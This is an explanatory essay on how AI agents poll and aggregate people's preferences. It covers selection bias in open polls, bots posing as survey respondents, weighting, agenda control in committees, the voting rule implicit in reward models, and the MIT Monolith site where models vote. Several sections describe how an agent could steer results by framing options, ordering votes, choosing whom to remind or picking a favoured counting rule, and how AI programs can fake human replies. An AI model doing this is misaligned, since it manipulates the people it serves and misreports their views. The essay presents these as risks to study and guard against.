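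The corrected survey was honest, but its terms affected who would take part. The 39 respondents had accepted an AI's invitation to give their opinions about AI publicly and without pay. People who distrust AI advice were probably less likely to accept, so the replies may overstate trust. Critics may also have taken part because they wanted to complain. We can't tell which happened from the replies alone, because they contain nothing about the people who ignored the invitation.

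### How a small correlation spoils a large sample

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed exactly how much damage this kind of selection does, in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018). For any sample from any population,

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

- The error is the average opinion in the sample minus the average in the whole population.
- ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between answering and holding the opinion. It is zero if people on both sides are equally likely to answer.
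- f is the share of the population that answers.
- σ is the standard deviation of opinion, which measures how much people differ. For a yes-or-no question it is at most 0.5, when opinion is evenly split.

Meng's formula follows from algebra alone. Suppose each person scores 1 for answering and 0 for not answering. The covariance between that score and opinion equals f times the error. By definition, ρ is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(f(1 − f)) and σ, and rearranging gives the formula. If everybody answers, as when the whole audience in the park votes on its own story, f is 1 and the error is zero.

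Suppose an agent asks its 100,000 followers whether it should do A or B, and 200 reply. The share who answer is 0.002, so the square root comes to about 22.3. If opinion is evenly split and the correlation is 0.02, the error is

0.02 × 22.3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.22, or 22 percentage points.

The agent would see about 72% for A when the true share was 50%. A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of individual answers. That error is about 22 points when n is 5, so the 200 replies are about as accurate as five random ones.

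When so few people reply, even a correlation of 0.02 reflects a large difference in behaviour. About 145 of the 50,000 people who prefer A replied, compared with about 55 of the 50,000 who prefer B. Supporters of A were therefore 2.6 times as likely to reply, which could easily happen if A is the option that excites people.

If the Village's 39 respondents had been a random sample, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question would have been about 16 points, meaning that about 95% of such samples would land within 16 points of the truth. This is too imprecise for most purposes, but the typical error would be only 8 points, much smaller than the 22-point error in the example. An agent that applied the usual formula to its 200 volunteers would report a margin of 7 points when its actual error was 22, about three times as large.

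The agent could not discover this from the replies, because ρ also depends on the people who didn't reply. Meng estimated ρ for the 2016 US presidential election by comparing a large survey with the actual result, and found a correlation of about −0.005 for Donald Trump's support. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. In the followers example, a correlation of 0.005 would give an error of about 6 points and make the 200 replies as accurate as 80 random ones. The correlation of 0.02 is only an illustration, but an agent's open poll has none of the controls of an academic survey.

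Collecting more replies in the same way may not help. If the agent repeats its post until 2,000 people have answered, and supporters of A are still 2.6 times as likely to reply, it will still get 72% for A and will be more confident in that wrong figure. The correlation has risen to about 0.06, which cancels the benefit of the larger share.

Elon Musk's Twitter polls had far more voters than an agent's survey is likely to attract. In December 2022 Musk asked his 122 million followers whether he should step down as head of Twitter and promised to abide by the result. Quartz reported 14 million votes in eight hours, nearly 57% of them for stepping down. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.03 percentage points. But when the polling company YouGov ran nine surveys similar to Musk's polls, the results differed widely from those on Twitter. YouGov ran its surveys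 a few weeks later, so some opinions may have changed, but probably not enough to explain large gaps across a series of questions.

As Twitter's owner, Musk could let his followers decide. After another poll, he claimed "Vox Populi, Vox Dei" (the voice of the people is the voice of God), but selection bias undermines that claim because the voters were people who followed him or came across the poll. Musk also did not always accept the first answer. When most voters wanted suspended journalists reinstated immediately, he said the poll had offered too many options and ran it again with two. He accepted the result when it came out the same.

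### Replies that no person wrote

Before the Village's agents sent out their survey, Opus 4.1 tested it on itself, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It analysed the results and concluded that the sample was biased, because everyone in it was young and preferred not to give a gender. Opus had chosen these respondents itself, but in an open online poll, an agent may not know that some respondents are programs.

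In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested how well a program could pass as a human respondent. The program answered as an invented person with a fixed age, education and background, and it stored its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which researchers insert to catch bots and careless people. It also got past questions designed to expose machines by asking for something that a model can do but hardly any person can.

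A small number of such replies could change a close result. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 of them, at about five cents each, would have reversed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US election. Smaller polls are even easier to change. If anyone with a link could have voted on the team outing, two fake votes would have put bowling ahead of the cooking class, six to five.

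Westwood's program could also infer what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that supported it, even without instructions to favour one side. Similarly, if the wording of an agent's poll reveals that the agent prefers A, programs built to be helpful may choose A. The results would then reflect the agent's own preference while appearing to come from hundreds of strangers. Human respondents do this too, but one program can do it thousands of times.

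In 2026 the Village's agents promoted their fundraiser mostly to other AI agents, on sites built for agents. One of these sites, a blogging platform called ClawPrint, had 37 writers and 187,460 comments. Tekofsky found that Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the comments, or 99.9%. Anyone who measured opinion on ClawPrint by counting comments would have measured little besides Opus's opinion.

Westwood showed that AI respondents can pass the usual checks, but did not measure how often they take real surveys. People who send fake replies usually want payment or influence, and the Village's unpaid survey offered little of either. A poll that decides how an agent spends money offers more. People can also mislead an agent without using AI. When the Village's agents competed to sell merchandise, viewers fooled them with an elaborate hoax about surging "squirrel stocks", according to AI Digest.

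Westwood recommends verifying that participants are real people and relying less on surveys that anyone can join. In practice, an agent could start from a list its principal already holds, such as a staff directory or a customer database, and send each person a link that works once. This stops one person from voting many times and lets the agent see who hasn't answered and remind them. It doesn't stop people from having their own AI assistants fill in the form. Stricter identity checks would make that harder, but some people would then refuse to take part or answer less frankly, which brings back the original selection problem.

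### What weighting can repair

Pollsters often correct an unbalanced sample by *weighting*, which means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population on known characteristics. Suppose the Village's 39 respondents were 30 men and 9 women, the population of interest is half men and half women, and 20 of the men and 3 of the women said they trusted AI advice. (These numbers are invented.) The raw result is 23 out of 39, or 59%. To give each sex half the total, the agent counts each man as 0.65 of a person and each woman as 2.17, and the result falls to 50%.

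The correction is right if the men who answered resemble other men and the women who answered resemble other women. If people who trust AI were instead twice as likely to answer, whatever their sex, the true figures would be 50% for men and 20% for women, or 35% overall. Weighting would then have removed 9 points of a 24-point error and left 15. The remaining error comes from the shortage of respondents who distrust AI. The agent can't weight for distrust because it doesn't know how common distrust is, which is what the survey was meant to find out.

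Good information about the population can make it possible to correct for even a very lopsided sample. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman, 2015) used daily polls of Xbox players to forecast the 2012 US presidential election. About 93% of the respondents were men, and 65% were under 30. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education, state, party, ideology and vote in the previous election, the estimates were about as good as those of leading pollsters. The researchers had hundreds of thousands of respondents, enough to include some older women, and they knew how people had voted last time, which is closely related to how people vote next. An agent with 39 replies and no facts about its followers has neither advantage.

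Weighting also makes a small sample less precise, because a few answers then make up much of the total. In the invented example, the 39 weighted replies are as precise as about 28 unweighted ones. Weighting can't help a group from which nobody replied, such as the late shift in the team poll. It can also make fake replies more harmful. In this sample, a program that claims to be a woman would count more than three times as much as a real man, so anyone trying to sway the result would do best to imitate an underrepresented group.

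If the agent can choose whom to contact, it will usually do better to ask fewer people and follow up with those who don't answer. Suppose it picks 60 followers at random, sends reminders, and gets 39 answers, a 65% response rate. A correlation of 0.02 between answering and opinion would then add an error of less than one point. A correlation ten times as large would add about 7 points, still far below the 22 points from the open post. The agent would also bother only 60 people instead of 100,000, though in the Village it would first need permission from the staff.

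## A flying club's questionnaire and the power to set the agenda

An agent that polls everyone it should and gets honest answers could still influence the result, because it decides which options people compare, in what order, and how to count the answers. This is called *agenda control*. In the 1970s two members of a flying club used it on their fellow members and then published an account of how they did it.

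Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged to a large flying club that had to decide how many aircraft its fleet should have, and of which kinds. As they explain in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), earlier discussions had narrowed the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members held strong and conflicting opinions about the remaining options. The club would meet once and decide by majority vote. Levine and Plott had their own preferences and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

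A meeting can't debate a few hundred fleets one at a time, so the agenda had to break the choice into smaller questions. Levine and Plott used a questionnaire to learn what the members wanted. They then arranged the agenda's questions so that a majority, voting on each in turn, would choose the fleet they themselves preferred, and the club chose it. They described the episode in *Agenda Influence and Its Implications* (Virginia Law Review, 1977).

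An earlier version of the work, *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (1975), attributes the influence to how an agenda groups the options. An invented example shows how this can work. Fleet A has only small aircraft, fleet B only large ones, and fleet C some of each. Of 100 members,

- 40 rank A first, then C, then B;
- 35 rank B first, then C, then A;
- 25 rank C first, then B, then A.

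In a direct vote, the mixed fleet C would beat A by 60 to 40 and B by 65 to 35. But the club could reasonably open the meeting with either of two questions, and they lead to different fleets. If it opens with "Should all our aircraft be the same size?" and members answer according to their favourite fleet, 75 say yes and C is eliminated. B then beats A by 60 to 40. If it opens with "Should we have any large aircraft?", 60 say yes, A is eliminated, and C beats B.

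Whoever writes the agenda has to guess how people will vote on such bundles. A member who likes A best and B least might vote against "the same size" to get rid of B. If 26 of the 75 did that, the mixed fleet would win the vote on the opening question by 51 to 49. Plott and Levine allowed for this by assuming that each member might follow any of several decision rules, each with some probability.

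The club might have picked the same fleet under any agenda, and a single meeting can't show whether it would have. Plott and Levine therefore ran laboratory committees as well, and concluded that the club's choice "cannot be dismissed as accidental". They said that an agenda could influence a committee within a range of circumstances, but that their principles for predicting its influence still needed improvement.

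The club's vote had standing because the members were choosing their own fleet. It was also responsive, since different votes would have led to different aircraft. But it depended on what Levine and Plott wanted, because they would have asked different questions if they had preferred a different fleet.

### Steering a committee in the laboratory

Forty years later, Plott returned to the subject with Brian Merlob in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods* (Plott and Merlob, 2017). Groups of ten Caltech students chose one of fifteen options. The researchers paid each student according to which option won, so they knew everybody's ranking. In every group, one option would have beaten each of the others in a direct vote. The researchers picked a different option as their target and tried to get the group to choose it without bribing anyone or changing the list of options.

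They split the ten students into two subcommittees of five, gave each about half of the options, and had all ten vote between the two subcommittees' choices. They designed one arrangement to make option B win. The group's overall favourite went to a subcommittee that preferred option G to it. The other subcommittee liked B best of its options, and the full group preferred B to G. B won all six times with this arrangement.

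The researchers got their target in 27 of 30 trials across five such arrangements. Picking options at random would have produced it in about two. The students made this easy by voting sincerely, choosing the option they preferred in 94.5% of their votes.

In another version, only a subcommittee's chair could second a motion, and the researchers tried to steer the group by appointing the right chair. That worked in 10 of 30 trials, close to the 12 their theory predicted. Afterwards they asked the students what they thought of each process.

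| | Target chosen | Students who thought the results reflected preferences | Students who thought the process fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members and options assigned to suit the target | 27 of 30 | 80% | 55% |
| A chair with sole power to second motions | 10 of 30 | 25% | 15% |

People noticed the chair's privilege and objected to it, but they mostly missed the method that controlled them far more reliably. The results for each version came from only two groups of ten, so the percentages are rough. The students also couldn't talk to one another and didn't know that the researchers had a target, so colleagues who can discuss the process would be harder to steer.

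### Why the last option can win

The order of votes can matter even when every vote is between two single options. Suppose all thirty people in the team from the opening example vote on their evening out. A is the cooking class, B is bowling and C is the escape room, and the team consists of three groups of ten:

- ten people rank A > B > C;
- ten rank B > C > A;
- ten rank C > A > B.

Twenty people prefer A to B, twenty prefer B to C, and twenty prefer C to A. Each person's ranking makes sense, but the majority goes round in a circle, which voting theorists call a *cycle*. If the agent puts two options to the vote and then sets the winner against the third, it has three possible agendas:

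| First vote | Second vote | The team gets |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, 20–10 | C beats A, 20–10 | the escape room |
| B beats C, 20–10 | A beats B, 20–10 | the cooking class |
| C beats A, 20–10 | B beats C, 20–10 | bowling |

The option that enters last always wins. An agent that leans towards the cooking class can get it chosen just by asking "Bowling or an escape room?" first. The team would see two decisive majorities, and nothing in the count would look wrong.

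People who know the order of the votes and one another's tastes can partly defend themselves. With the agenda in the top row, the ten who like cooking best can foresee that it will lose to the escape room, which they like least, while bowling would beat it. If they vote for bowling in the first vote, bowling wins both votes and they get their second choice. But an agent that expects such strategic voting can get the cooking class by putting cooking against the escape room first and leaving bowling until last. Those who most want the escape room would see that it would lose to bowling, their least favourite, and would switch to cooking.

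### How far a series of votes can lead

With three options, an agenda-setter can choose among only three results. When options differ in two or more respects, such as the size and price of a fleet, each option is a point in a space, and almost always every point loses a majority vote to some other point. McKelvey (1976) proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that in this case a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other.

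Three friends choosing a picnic spot illustrate the theorem. Ruth, Omar and Pia live at the corners of a triangle with 10-kilometre sides, and each prefers whichever spot is nearer home. They start with the middle of the triangle, 5.77 kilometres from each home. An organiser then proposes three other spots in turn, each against the current one.

| Spot | From Ruth's | From Omar's | From Pia's | Who votes for it |
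|---|---|---|---|---|
| The middle | 5.77 km | 5.77 km | 5.77 km | |
| Proposal 1 | 5.73 km | 5.73 km | 11.46 km | Ruth and Omar |
| Proposal 2 | 5.67 km | 15.16 km | 11.43 km | Ruth and Pia |
| Proposal 3 | 20.58 km | 15.07 km | 11.32 km | Omar and Pia |

Each proposal passes by two to one, and after three votes everybody has much further to travel than at the start. All three would rather go back to the middle, but only the organiser can propose it. McKelvey's later article, *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), extends the theorem to a much wider range of preferences and confirms that an agenda can end at a point everyone likes less than some alternative.

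The theorem gives the organiser control only under demanding assumptions, which Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) list in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*. The setter must know everyone's preferences and be able to offer as many proposals as the plan requires, however much they differ from one another. Voters must vote sincerely and act on the slightest difference, as Ruth does when she votes to save 40 metres. The existing arrangement must also enter the voting at the start.

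Changing that last condition alone removes much of the setter's power. British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts the status quo in the final vote. Under this procedure, the organiser would have to end by asking "Proposal 3 or the middle?" and would lose three to nothing. A setter could only get something that a majority prefers to the status quo.

Feld and colleagues also measured how hard it is to move a group away from the centre of its opinions. They use the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the voters' favourite points on either side. The larger the yolk, the more freedom the setter has. For the three friends its radius is 2.9 kilometres, which is big compared with the triangle, so three votes were enough to move the picnic a long way. When the yolk is small, the setter can easily move a group towards the centre but needs an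 impractically long agenda to move it outward.

According to Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I*, McKelvey was replying to the economist Gordon Tullock, who had argued that cycles would usually stay within small areas and so hardly mattered. McKelvey showed that cycles have no such limits. But Feld and colleagues showed that a setter with an ordinary agenda will often find it hard to exploit them, which partly supports Tullock's conclusion.

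### Three winners from one set of rankings

The preferences of the hundred flying-club members in the invented example don't form a cycle. The fleet options lie on a line from small aircraft to large, and nobody ranks the mixed fleet in the middle last. *Agenda Manipulation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that McKelvey's result doesn't apply to options on a single line. If everyone also has one favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it, the median voter's favourite wins. Here 40 members are on the "small" side and 35 on the "large" side, so the median member is one of the 25 who want the mix.

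That guarantee holds when the club compares fleets two at a time, but many groups count in other ways:

| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality: most first choices | A 40, B 35, C 25 | A |
| Runoff between the top two | B 60, A 40 | B |
| Borda count: two points for a first place, one for a second | A 80, B 95, C 125 | C |
| Pairwise majority: beat every other option directly | C beats A 60–40 and B 65–35 | C |

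All hundred members rank the fleets honestly, and every row uses the same rankings. Fleet A wins under plurality voting, although 60 members rank it last. The mixed fleet beats each of the others head to head, but a runoff eliminates it immediately because few members rank it first.

All four rules have respectable defenders, so an agent that has collected full rankings could do what Baum warned of. It could report whichever result it prefers and give a sound argument for the rule that produced it.

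### Pooled comparisons amount to a Borda count

Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on a voting rule too, though developers often don't think of it as one. They use people's comparisons of pairs of responses to fit a *reward model*, which gives every response a score r. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, says that the chance of someone preferring a to b is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

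This suits a group whose members share one ranking and sometimes make mistakes. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when people's rankings differ and the model doesn't know who made which comparison, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count.

Here, an option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. In the flying club, C's count is (60% + 65%)/2 = 62.5%, B's is 47.5% and A's is 40%. These are the scores in the points table on a different scale.

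Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the best-fitting scores, no small change to any one score would improve the fit. By calculus, this means that each option's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. Raising an option's score raises its predicted chance of winning against each rival, so an option that wins more often on average must have a higher score.

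For the club, the fitted model predicts that C beats A 65% of the time, C beats B 60% of the time and B beats A 55% of the time. The true figures are 60%, 65% and 60%. Every prediction is off by five percentage points, but each option's average win rate is exactly right.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen evenly at random, and a model that can give any option any score. Real reward models are trained on a sparse set of comparisons and have to generalise from them, so the Borda count describes the method's result under ideal conditions more than the behaviour of any particular system.

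A Borda count also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college. Its developer asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to them, while for the other 20% it is worth +10. On average the information is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But the chatbot learns to leave it out, because 80% of the comparisons favour doing so. More data wouldn't help, because a comparison records which option someone prefers but not by how much. Ignoring the strength of preferences can be useful, though, when a few people with extreme views would otherwise outweigh everybody else.

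Later work complicates the picture. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to Ernst Zermelo, whose work long predates language models. They point out that many developers first replace the answers to each comparison with the majority's choice. This produces a different rule, named after Arthur Copeland, which ranks options by how many direct contests they win. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that the method does respect pairwise majorities if a single person labels each comparison. The two findings are consistent because, with one answer per pair, every contest is a clean win, so averaging wins is the same as counting them.

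A developer can also choose the rule deliberately. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, match different voting rules to different loss functions, the formulas that measure a model's error during training. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) connects work on another training method, Nash learning from human feedback, to a rule called maximal lotteries, which can settle a cycle with a random draw. In the thirty-person team, maximal lotteries would give each of the three evenings a one-in-three chance, and the order of the votes would no longer matter.

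### Adding an option

Suppose 60 people prefer X to Y and 40 prefer Y to X, so X wins. Then somebody adds Z, a copy of Y that everyone finds slightly worse. The 60 now rank X > Y > Z and the 40 rank Y > Z > X. Under the Borda count, X has 120 points, Y has 140 and Z has 40, so Y wins, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y.

X would still beat either of the others by 60 to 40 in a direct vote. The Borda count can reject an option that beats every other, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the faults that reward models inherit from it. Voters can also exploit the Borda count. If everyone liked Z least, an honest count would give X 160 points and Y 140, but the 40 who prefer Y could make it win by pretending to prefer Z to X.

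Halpern and colleagues observe that when a language model writes the options, near-copies appear without anyone planning them, because the model tends to produce the same answer in several phrasings. The same near-copies can help the agent's favourite under one voting rule and hurt it under another. In the team poll, if the agent had listed two similar cooking classes and the class's five supporters had split three to two, bowling would have won with its four votes.

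In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking without cycles and also meet three modest conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, so should the group. The group's order of X and Y should depend only on how people rank those two, not on what they think of Z. And no single person's ranking should settle the group's regardless of the others. Pairwise majority fails because it can produce a cycle, as it did for the thirty colleagues, and the Borda count fails because adding Z changed the order of X and Y. The theorem does not make voting arbitrary, because it covers every possible set of rankings, and many real groups have rankings that cause no trouble, like those of the hundred club members under pairwise majority. It also does not directly cover methods that use how strongly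 people feel, though such methods need a way to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's.

### Control by whoever runs the vote

Computer scientists have studied how much a dishonest organiser can influence the result of a vote. In *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (1992), John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick considered a chair who knows how everyone will vote and wants a particular candidate to win. The chair can't alter ballots but can add or remove candidates or voters, or divide the voters into groups that vote separately.

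Removing an option can be enough. If the flying club counts first choices only, a chair can get any of the three fleets:

- with all three on the ballot, A wins with 40 votes;
- without C, B beats A by 60 to 40;
- without B, C beats A by 60 to 40.

Under pairwise majority, C wins every vote it takes part in, so a chair who dislikes it can stop it only by keeping it off the ballot, which members would probably notice. More generally, adding options can never turn a loser into a pairwise winner, because the option that beat it is still there.

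An agent can change who votes without turning anybody away. It might send reminders only to people whose past messages suggest that they like bowling, or close the poll when its preferred option is ahead. Under plurality, the agent can easily work out whom to invite, because each new supporter adds a vote for that option. This is harder under pairwise majority, where a new voter affects several contests at once and may help the option in one while hurting it in another.

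Bartholdi and colleagues proved that some of these problems are *NP-hard*, which means that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case in a manageable time. Choosing which candidates to add or remove is NP-hard under plurality, and so is choosing which voters to add or remove under pairwise majority. They saw this as a possible defence against rigging, because the chair might be unable to work out which changes would produce the desired result.

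The defence is weak against an agent with a short menu. If the agent has ten options to include or leave out, there are only 1,024 possible menus, and a computer can test them all in well under a second. NP-hardness also concerns the worst cases, so the agent may still be able to solve the case it faces. The harder task for the agent would be predicting how people will vote, which the theory assumes the chair already knows.

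### Rare cycles and fixed rules

Many people who run votes will think this problem is exaggerated because cycles are uncommon. If three people each choose one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, produce a cycle. As the group grows, the figure approaches 8.8%. Real opinions aren't random, and cycles become rarer or disappear when people broadly agree about what distinguishes the options, as with small, mixed and large fleets.

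This is a good reply to anyone who thinks majority preferences usually form cycles. It matters less for an agent's poll, because most of the methods described here work without a cycle. The opening question about aircraft size and the runoff each eliminated a fleet that would have beaten both others. In Plott and Merlob's experiments, every group had a clear overall favourite, and the researchers usually got the group to choose something else.

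A more practical answer is to fix the agenda before voting begins. Feld and colleagues describe a 1984 result by Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast about setters who must announce the whole agenda in advance. If voters know which options beat which, they can look ahead and vote strategically. The setter then can't reach any option that the status quo *covers*. Leaving ties aside, one option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. This rules out proposals like the distant picnic spot, but it doesn't protect the thirty colleagues, because no option in their cycle covers another and the agent could still get any of the three.

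*Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* objects that results of this kind consider only one sort of agenda, in which each new proposal is put to a vote against the winner so far. Committees and legislatures use other sorts, and a setter who can choose among them can again influence the outcome, even when voters are strategic. *No Way Out* (2025) models a committee that makes policy over time. In its model, the conditions that stop any agenda from changing the outcome also let a special-interest group with enough money and information get its policy adopted more often, sometimes by influencing a single decision.

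Fixing a rule early stops an agent from counting the votes and then deciding that a runoff would be fairer. But Levine and Plott also had their agenda ready before the meeting, and they could still use it to steer the club because they had written it after reading the answers to the questionnaire.

A manager can therefore do more by settling the procedure in the original instructions, before the agent polls anyone. The manager could write, "Let people add options until Wednesday. Then have everyone rank the list, and book whichever beats all the others in direct comparisons. If none does, draw lots." Some methods, such as the Schulze method, choose a winner without a draw when the group's preferences form a cycle. The agent would still word the options and start the list. It might also have read months of the team's messages before receiving the instructions, and so already know roughly what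 it would learn from a questionnaire.

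## A ballot shared by AI models and people: MIT's Monolith

An agent that writes the options and counts the votes could also vote. On Monolith, a 2026 website from the MIT Media Lab, AI models write questions and vote on them. People may vote too, and the site records the result as a decision. Most of the questions are about invented cities and companies, but a few are about how to improve Monolith.

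MIT Media Lab's *How the Human Window Works* describes the stages of a round:

1. The models vote, and the site shows their result.
2. People with an invitation code see that result, then use sliders to divide their own vote. They can put it on the options or hand up to 95% of it to the models.
3. When voting closes, the models learn how many people took part and may pass some of their own votes to the human side.

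### How a vote reaches an option

Monolith counts votes by a method that Sakai, Atchade-Adelomou and colleagues (2025), in *Propagational Proxy Voting*, adapted from liquid democracy. In liquid democracy, people either vote themselves or give their whole vote to someone else, who may pass it on. Propagational proxy voting lets them split it:

1. Each voter divides one vote among options, other voters and groups.
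2. Any share that reaches an option stays there.
3. A voter who receives a share passes it on in the same proportions as their own vote. A group divides its share among its members.
4. The count repeats step 3 until almost nothing is still moving. The option with the most votes wins.

In one Monolith round, two models chose different options. Each put 0.7 of its vote on its own choice and passed 0.3 to the other. Of the 0.3 it received from the first model, the second put 0.21 on its own choice and sent 0.09 back, which was then split the same way. After repeated splits, about 0.77 of the first model's vote reached its own choice and 0.23 reached the second's. If two voters each gave the other everything, their votes would circulate forever. The 95% cap prevents this by making everyone put some of their vote on an option.

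Sakai and colleagues tried the method with 69 students, who divided their votes among 20 proposals for city spending in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Recycling bins won with 4.60 votes, and the last proposal got 2.30. The researchers then recounted the same answers with a version of liquid democracy, ignoring groups and giving each student's whole vote to their top choice. Pedestrian safety won that count with 15.89 votes. They suggest that the first result was less extreme because students could express more. But students could also give shares to categories such as "Environment", and the count divided those shares equally among the category's proposals, which would have evened out the totals whatever the students thought of each proposal.

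### One person and two models

Round 1 asked which change to the code would most increase Monolith's ability to make "attention-grabbing autonomous decisions". The options were to learn from audience engagement (A), score topics before using them (B), tidy the code (C) or publish a feed of topics (D). OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 voted. A third model, Grok 4.5, timed out. One person took part, and MIT Media Lab's *Which code-driven improvement would most increase monolith's ability* gives all three ballots:

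| Share given to | GPT 5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | The person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, learn from engagement | 1 | 1 | 0.286 |
| D, publish a feed | 0 | 0 | 0.429 |
| the models as a group | 0 | 0 | 0.286 |

Both models had put their whole votes on A, so the 0.286 that the person gave them went to A too. A finished with 1 + 1 + 0.286 + 0.286 = 2.57 votes, and D with 0.43. According to the site, D was the human vote, and the machines alone would also have chosen A.

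D was the person's favourite option, but more of their vote ended up on A (0.571) than on D (0.429). A thousand more people voting the same way would only have increased A's lead.

If n people each put a share x on D and the rest on A or the models, D gains nx votes and A gains n(1 − x). A starts two votes ahead, so D wins if

n(2x − 1) > 2.

If people put their whole vote on D (x = 1), it would take three of them. If x = 0.75, it would take five, and if x is 0.5 or less, no number would be enough.

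These figures assume that the models give nothing to the human side, as happened in round 1. If each model had given it a share b, one person voting only for D would have brought D to 1 + 2b and left A with 2 − 2b, so D would have won if b was more than a quarter. As it was, the only human voter could not have changed the result with any ballot, though a group of three could have.

### Do two models count as two voters?

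Monolith asked each of the two models the question eight times and got A all sixteen times. It sensibly counted these answers as two votes, because asking the same model again adds little. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models judge questions such as whether a program was correct. The median correlation between errors was 1.00 when they asked the same model repeatedly, and about 0.6 between open-weight models of different families.

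The eight answers also determine how much of its vote a model keeps. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026), each voter is a group of eight answers from one model. The more a group's answers agree, the more of its vote it keeps, and it passes the rest to groups with similar written reasoning. A group that splits six to two keeps 70%, and a unanimous group keeps everything. On 12,032 exam questions, this method was right 42.2% of the time, against 40.7% for a simple majority of the groups. But agreement is only a rough guide to being right, and on one engineering question, answers agreed more closely within the groups that were wrong than within those that were right. *Beyond Majority*, a Media Lab thesis, found in a second study that the method mostly gave the same results as majority voting on single-choice questions.

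Different models also share mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. The number of independent votes that k correlated voters are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. It was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been.

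Kohli measured a correlation of 0.588 between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier OpenAI model and an earlier Claude, which makes the pair worth about 1.26 votes. If Monolith's two models were as strongly correlated and the site gave them that many votes, two people voting for D could have outvoted them.

There is no answer key for choosing which Monolith features to build, so a measure based on errors fits that choice only loosely. Evidence from open-ended questions is more relevant but less clear. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares numerical representations of different models' answers and reports average similarities of 71% to 82%. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that even answers with different ideas scored 0.70 to 0.72 when they responded to the same prompt, so much of the similarity may come from the shared question.

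Voters don't normally have to be independent. A couple who always agree still get two votes, because the result affects both of them. But if a model has a vote because its judgement is useful, a second model that makes the same mistakes adds little.

### A question that favoured one answer

The question's wording may partly explain why the models agreed. The goal stated in its introduction was a system that would write more appealing topics, run dependably without human help and get better at "learning from outcomes". Option A, which was to record how people responded to topics and use that to generate new ones, closely matched the last aim. In several of its explanations, Claude cited "learning from outcomes" as a reason to choose A.

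Nobody could vote against trying to grab attention, because the question assumed that aim and all four options shared it. The sliders offered only those options and the models. Whoever wrote the question therefore had the kind of agenda control that the flying club's organisers used.

The page for round 1 doesn't name an author, but its introduction begins "After reviewing the current Phoenix code", which suggests that a program wrote it. Phoenix is the web framework that Monolith runs on. MIT Media Lab's *Decision Round Dashboard* credits rounds 6 to 16 to GPT 5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.5 in turn, the same three models that the site lists as voters.

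The person in round 1 also saw the models' choice before voting. The shares given to A and to the models may reflect a real preference or the effect of seeing that choice first, and we can't tell which from a single ballot. The share given to D is better evidence of what the person wanted, because it went against the models' choice.

### When one person could have decided

Other rounds were much closer, so one more vote could have mattered. The next table covers five rounds without human ballots. MIT Media Lab repeated the first question word for word in round 4. Round 9, *Designing a Fair Curb-Use Policy*, is about street parking and deliveries in a fictional city. The other three come from an earlier run of the site with three models: *What is the highest-impact improvement we should make next* (round 51), *Municipal Congestion Pricing Design* (round 72) and *City Curbside Space Allocation*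 (round 88). The last column assumes that people could have voted, put their whole vote on one rival option and received nothing from the models.

| Round | Models' individual answers | Final count | People needed to change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A 16 | A 2.00 | 3 |
| 9 | A 8, E 6, B 2 | A 1.00, E 1.00 | 1 |
| 51 | A 11, C 9, D 4 | A 1.93, C 1.07 | 1 |
| 72 | E 24 | E 3.00 | 4 |
| 88 | A 19, B 2, F 2, D 1 | A 3.00 | 4 |

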